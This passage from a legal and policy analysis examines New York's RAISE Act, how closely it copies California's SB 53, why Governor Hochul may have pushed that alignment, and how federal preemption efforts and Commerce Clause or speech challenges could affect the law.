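In the findings of their June discussion draft, Obernolte and Trahan describe AI development as a matter of national economic significance and international competitiveness "requiring uniform Federal oversight". Trahan's office argues that safety standards belong at the federal level, where the government can carry them out better. It adds that having state attorneys general help enforce a single standard means that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". In a statement released by Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, says it would spare smaller companies by covering only those that spend heavily on AI.

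The danger from these models is national too. A model that helps someone make a weapon threatens people in Ohio as much as people in Brooklyn. That is a reason to have a federal law, but not a reason for it to override New York's. To justify that, the sponsors have to point to the cost of complying with several sets of rules. This cost is probably modest while the state laws are this similar, but it would grow if many more states passed different ones.

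On the other side of the debate, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups asked for binding federal standards, independent audits and "a strong floor" that lets states go further. They cited whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents with AI agents, and told Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

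That last complaint doesn't fit the July bill well, because the federal duties as written are mostly stricter than New York's. State authority is more valuable as a backup. An administration that dislikes a federal law could decline to enforce it, and a ceiling would leave New York unable to do anything about that. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, makes the related point that Congress would be displacing named state laws when its own version might not survive review.

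### The outlook for 2027

H.R. 9925 will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control of Congress that month, so they will chair the committees and choose which bills reach a vote. Trahan's proposal for a federal minimum that states can exceed has better prospects in the new Congress than a bill that prevents states from going beyond the federal standard.

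Trump is the main obstacle to a strict federal law. On the day Trahan released her summary, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house, so a strict law would need many Republican votes. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a bill that only removed state laws would have trouble getting past the Democrats.

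This deadlock suits New York because the RAISE Act stands if Congress does nothing. The deal most likely to end the deadlock would give Trump a single national rule and Democrats strict federal duties, roughly what the FRONTIER Act offered in July. Such a deal would override most of New York's law but keep much of its substance in federal law.

Congress could also put preemption in the annual defence bill, since it passes one every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. This year's bill doesn't appear to contain any preemption text, although negotiators can add provisions late. Trump has fought over technology policy in a defence bill before, vetoing one in December 2020 partly because it left in place the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode him on New Year's Day.

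## Whether matching California's SB 53 was meant to protect the law, and whether it does

The FRONTIER Act would treat New York's and California's laws almost the same way, because most of the amended RAISE Act repeats SB 53 word for word. Hochul proposed copying SB 53 in the same week that Trump signed his order, and DLA Piper suggested that New York might be retreating under federal pressure, though there is little public evidence for that. Whatever she intended, the copying could make the act easier to defend.

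### From SB 53 to the final deal

- June 2025: New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act.
- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53.
- 19 November 2025: A draft of Trump's order leaked. It criticised SB 53 by name.
- 8 December 2025: Trump and Sacks announced that an order was coming, and Hochul called up the bill.
- 9 December 2025: Hochul sent legislators a rewrite that was nearly a copy of SB 53.
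- 11 December 2025: Trump signed the order, which no longer mentioned SB 53.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signed the June bill, having agreed with legislators to replace it with SB 53's text plus some stricter provisions.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signed the replacement.

The industry was asking for uniform rules well before the federal government threatened states over their AI laws. In June, the trade association NetChoice told Hochul in its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) that the bill would add to a "harmful patchwork" of state laws, and called AI "a quintessential instrument of interstate and international commerce". Tech Brew (2025) reported that venture capital firms and industry groups were still lobbying against the bill on 18 November, one day before the draft order leaked. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, insiders thought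 a veto unlikely once SB 53 had passed, but worried that industry pressure would weaken the bill.

On 9 December, SB 53 was also an odd model for a governor who wanted to avoid a fight with Trump, because the only public version of his order attacked it. Crowell's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025) had pointed this out to the law firm's clients in November. Hochul's staff might have heard that the White House would drop the passage, or expected SB 53 to become the national standard, but there is no public sign of either.

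### What Hochul said about her reasons

Hochul explained her position most fully in the approval memorandum she issued with her signature. She complained that the June bill lacked "adequate specificity" and listed the changes she had agreed to. Developers would publish frameworks "with standardized criteria to promote transparency" and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office would receive the reports. The passage in DWT includes one more concession, which let the original developer describe the limits of what it knew in its incident report if an unaffiliated company had modified the model.

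These are complaints about vague drafting and about what a company can reasonably know. They explain why she wanted changes, but not why she took the new text from California. (The promised sentence about modified models isn't in the final law, either. The closest thing is a clause that lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.)

In her signing statement, which Rubin reproduces, Hochul came closer to explaining the choice of text. She said the law builds on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". That could be a reply to companies that wanted one set of rules, or to Trump's complaint about fifty different ones. But in the same sentence she criticised the federal government for failing to regulate, which sounds more like an attempt to fill a gap than to avoid a lawsuit.

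The best evidence for legal caution is one line in WSKG's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025), a public radio report published three days before she signed the bill. The report paraphrases Hochul as acknowledging that the executive order was now part of her decision-making. The remarks it quotes are from 8 December, when Trump had announced the order but not signed it. In them, Hochul said it would be "devastating" for Washington to stop states from protecting their citizens. Taking the order into account could mean softening the bill to avoid a lawsuit or signing it to make a point.

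Nobody involved in the negotiations appears to have said publicly that fear of a federal lawsuit prompted the rewrite. Bores played down the threat on KALW (2025) while the talks were still going on. He pointed out that the US attorney general and any company could already have sued over state AI laws, and he called the order more of a political message, though as the bill's sponsor he was unlikely to say otherwise. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) note in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, that Hochul never publicly explained the shift towards SB 53.

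### How good the evidence is for each explanation

#### Industry pressure

This explanation has the best support. Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, told WSKG that California's law was workable and that New York should copy it. Axios reported that AI companies and start-ups had also urged a text closer to SB 53. Lobbyists had asked Hochul to remove the ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, arguing that it was vague. Her rewrite removed the ban, and her memo objected to vagueness.

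Both sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, blamed the industry. Fox News quoted Gounardes as writing on X that New York could lead on safety or "cave to the pressure" of big technology companies. Both men were bargaining with Hochul at the time and had a reason to embarrass her, so their word isn't conclusive.

Outside observers mostly agree with them, but they are inferring this. Berman and Oberfield, two New York lawyers, write that technology companies' views led Hochul to temper the bill. Andrews also attributes the changes to industry pressure. Phillips-Robins and Singer think following SB 53 probably looked less likely to provoke the industry.

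Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group had told legislators it preferred some of the original bill's wording. So Hochul wasn't simply copying a lobbyist's list. With ten days to act, she may have found it easier to adopt the text of California's law, which the industry had already fought over and come to accept.

#### Hochul's economic and electoral interests

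The evidence is circumstantial. Hochul faced re-election in 2026. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her. But supporters of the bill raised money for her too, and a fundraiser Bores held brought in $250,000. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that she had let the bill sit for months to get as much money as she could from both sides.

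The super PAC Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores in the week of the rewrite. Bores took the campaign as "a message to the governor". An anonymous source offered Lapowsky a guess about Hochul: "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said donations had no effect on the governor's decisions. Route Fifty suggested only that unhappy technology billionaires could turn on Hochul next.

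She also had an economic reason to keep the industry happy. "We are an AI supportive state," she said on 8 December, and she has put state money into AI computing. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes her long habit of steering between the policies of labour unions and those of business. All this makes the motive plausible, but nobody has connected a donation or an advertisement to the wording of the act. The motive is also hard to separate from industry pressure, since a governor who feared the industry's money might have sent the same rewrite as one who accepted its arguments.

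#### The sponsors' wish to save the bill

This explains why legislators accepted California's text, but not why Hochul proposed it. The evidence is fairly good, because people close to the talks expected a veto if the two sides couldn't agree. Bores and Gounardes gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on computing costs that would have covered developers with powerful models and little revenue.

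The sponsors got several things in return, City & State reports. Besides the 72-hour deadline and the new office, they won a requirement that developers describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, where California asks only how they "approach" it. Bores said the result proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Each of these gains moved New York away from California, so if both sides wanted to protect the law by matching SB 53, the sponsors spent the last week of the talks working against that aim.

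#### Legal caution

This is the weakest of the four explanations, and the text of the RAISE Act counts against it. New York copied most of SB 53 but left out the two clauses at the end that defer to the federal government. Under those clauses, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer, or where federal law preempts it, according to the copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

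The clause on preemption changes nothing, because valid federal law overrides state law anyway. The clause on contracts has an effect, and a state worried mainly about federal lawsuits would have had a good reason to keep it. It isn't public who dropped the clauses or when. Hochul's first proposal may have included them.

The legislative findings in New York's *S. 8828* (2026) copy so much from California's that they list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers. Yet they leave out California's finding about avoiding burdens on smaller companies, which would have been useful in a Commerce Clause case. None of the ten findings mentions California, uniform rules or interstate commerce. The legislature had time to add a finding on these subjects. The Senate passed the bill by 58 to 1 on 28 January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026),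 nearly three weeks after the Justice Department created its task force.

Hochul probably copied SB 53 mainly to satisfy the industry. She may have seen some legal protection as a bonus, since uniform rules address the companies' complaint and part of Trump's. The claim that she did it to avoid a federal lawsuit rests on one paraphrased sentence and the timing.

### Where the two laws differ

The two laws use the same computing and $500 million revenue thresholds and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Both require frameworks that cover the same ten topics and transparency reports with the same contents. The table lists the main differences.

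| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" each topic |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule the state accepts |
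| Registration | None | Every two years for large developers |
| Payment towards the state's costs | None | A share from each large developer |
| Responsible body | Existing Office of Emergency Services | New office, DIGIT, which can add reporting duties |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
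| Conflict with a federal contract | State law gives way | No such clause |

SB 53 protects whistleblowers more than the RAISE Act does. It forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. Phillips-Robins and Singer think New York omitted these protections because its existing employment law may already provide them.

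### The patchwork complaint

Copying SB 53 helps New York most against the complaint that states burden companies with conflicting rules. A developer that already complies with California's law has done most of the work needed to comply with New York's. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the two states as having "largely converged", and Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) thanked Hochul for the result. The Justice Department could still object in court to a patchwork of state AI laws in general, but frontier safety would be a poor example.

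Matching SB 53 also makes it harder for Commerce to justify listing New York's law without listing California's. On 5 February 2026, Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that the two laws no longer seemed to be the administration's main targets. Two weeks later, Representatives Evans and Langworthy still asked Commerce to list the RAISE Act, though they were describing an older version of the bill.

The laws may not stay this similar. From 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers. If California's legislature raised its computing threshold to 10²⁷ operations, New York's would stay at 10²⁶ until New York changed it. DIGIT can also add reporting duties that California doesn't have. Even without amendments, the two attorneys general could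 interpret the same sentence differently, and a developer that published one false framework could be penalized in both states.

### The burden on interstate commerce

New York can argue that its law adds little cost for developers that already comply with SB 53, but that argument depends on SB 53 remaining in force. If a court struck down California's law, or California repealed it, New York could no longer say that developers would have to pay for the framework anyway, and a challenger could attribute its full cost to New York's law.

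The same overlap that may keep the act's burden small also lets challengers argue that it achieves little. Lapowsky wrote that repeating SB 53 in New York would be largely redundant, since the big developers already had to comply with it in California. New York would reply that its attorney general can now act when California's doesn't, and that the state hears of emergencies sooner. Those benefits should be enough under Pike balancing if the burden is also small.

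Copying SB 53 helps less against the theory that New York controls conduct outside its borders. It keeps a developer in San Francisco from arguing that New York is overriding California's policy, because California has chosen nearly the same one. But a developer based in a state with no frontier safety law can still argue that New York is filling that gap without that state's consent.

Removing the ban on releasing dangerous models was the more important change. The ban was one of the hardest provisions to defend in a Commerce Clause case, whether or not Hochul removed it for that reason.

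### Whether two states can look like a national regulator

Opponents can use the match with SB 53 as an argument against New York's law. When two states as large as California and New York adopt one rule, few AI companies can avoid it, so the rule works much like national regulation that Congress never passed. Supporters have said so too. Samuels told WSKG that "there would be a de facto national standard" because every major technology company is in both states. After signing the act, Hochul wrote on X that New York was "setting the national standard". Evans and Langworthy criticized New York as a "de facto national regulator", and lawyers challenging the act could cite all three remarks together.

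The remarks would sound bad in court, but they probably wouldn't change the result. Under the Commerce Clause, a judge looks at what New York's law does, and a valid state law doesn't become invalid because another state has the same one. States also often copy each other's laws. All fifty have adopted all or most of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business transactions, and it makes trade between them easier.

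A challenger might add that states need Congress's consent to make certain agreements with each other. The Justice Department tried a version of this argument in 2019, when it sued California for linking its carbon market with Quebec's, and a federal judge ruled for California the next year. The argument would be weaker against New York, which has no agreement with California. New York's legislature copied California's text, and either state can change its own law without asking the other.

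The objection makes more sense as a case for a federal law, since only Congress can give the rest of the country a say.

### Speech claims and federal preemption

Matching SB 53 gives New York no protection against a speech claim. A developer that objects to publishing its opinions about catastrophic risk has the same objection in both states. New York compels slightly more speech, because its law requires the framework "in detail". A challenger could also ask why New York needs to require a document that California already makes the company publish online. New York would answer that one web page can satisfy both laws, so its own law adds very little speech.

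The rewrite also left New York with more to lose in a free-speech challenge, because it removed the ban on dangerous releases. The ban regulated conduct, so it could have survived even if the challenge succeeded. Without it, a ruling against the requirement to publish frameworks and risk summaries would remove most of the law's benefit to the public.

Matching SB 53 doesn't protect the act from Congress either, which Phillips-Robins and Singer considered the most likely source of preemption. Congress can displace two similar laws as easily as one. The similarity may even make preemption easier by giving Congress a tested text to copy, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors largely did. Companies that lobbied for New York to copy California may find a federal copy acceptable even if it displaces both state laws.

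### A ruling on SB 53

Since the wording is the same, a court that ruled on SB 53 would in effect be judging much of the RAISE Act too. If the Ninth Circuit struck down California's risk summary requirement, its decision wouldn't bind judges in New York, but a developer challenging the RAISE Act would cite it prominently. A ruling in California's favour would help New York just as much.

Opponents can choose which state's law to challenge first. They would probably choose California's for a speech claim, because the Ninth Circuit has already ruled against that state's social media reporting law, while the Second Circuit has been fairly tolerant of required factual disclosures. A court could then rule against wording that New York shares with California in a case to which New York wasn't a party. Attorney General Letitia James could file a brief in support of California, but she wouldn't control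 the defence. If California won, a different company could still bring the same claim in New York.

A decision on SB 53 would not address the provisions that New York added, which are registration, the fee and the 72-hour deadline. California has none of them, so New York would have to defend them alone. A challenger could attack only these additions. If that challenge succeeded, the remaining law would be close to the rewrite that Hochul first proposed.

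### Whether either state would accept a federal standard instead

Both laws would accept compliance with a federal standard instead, but only for incident reports. New York copied this option from California, including the rule that a developer violates state law if it chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it. Because the state agency can designate federal guidance as well as law, even a voluntary standard could qualify. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe this option as a way to satisfy the states' transparency requirements, which makes it sound broader than it is.

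If a federal agency required incident reports within ten days, California could accept that in place of its own fifteen-day deadline. New York probably couldn't, because ten days is much weaker than its 72-hour deadline. New York also requires copies of the federal reports, which California doesn't.

California makes more room for federal policy in other ways. When its Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must follow any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The clause on federal contracts could matter sooner. Suppose a developer's contract for a secret Defense Department project forbade it to tell anyone outside the project about a failure of the model. If the failure counted as a critical safety incident, California's reporting duty would give way to the contract. New York lets the company black out national security information in documents it publishes,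 but the act has no similar exception for the report the company owes DIGIT within 72 hours.

The Justice Department could then argue that New York was interfering with federal operations, one of the few grounds on which it can clearly sue a state. DIGIT could probably prevent that dispute by adopting California's contract clause as a rule.
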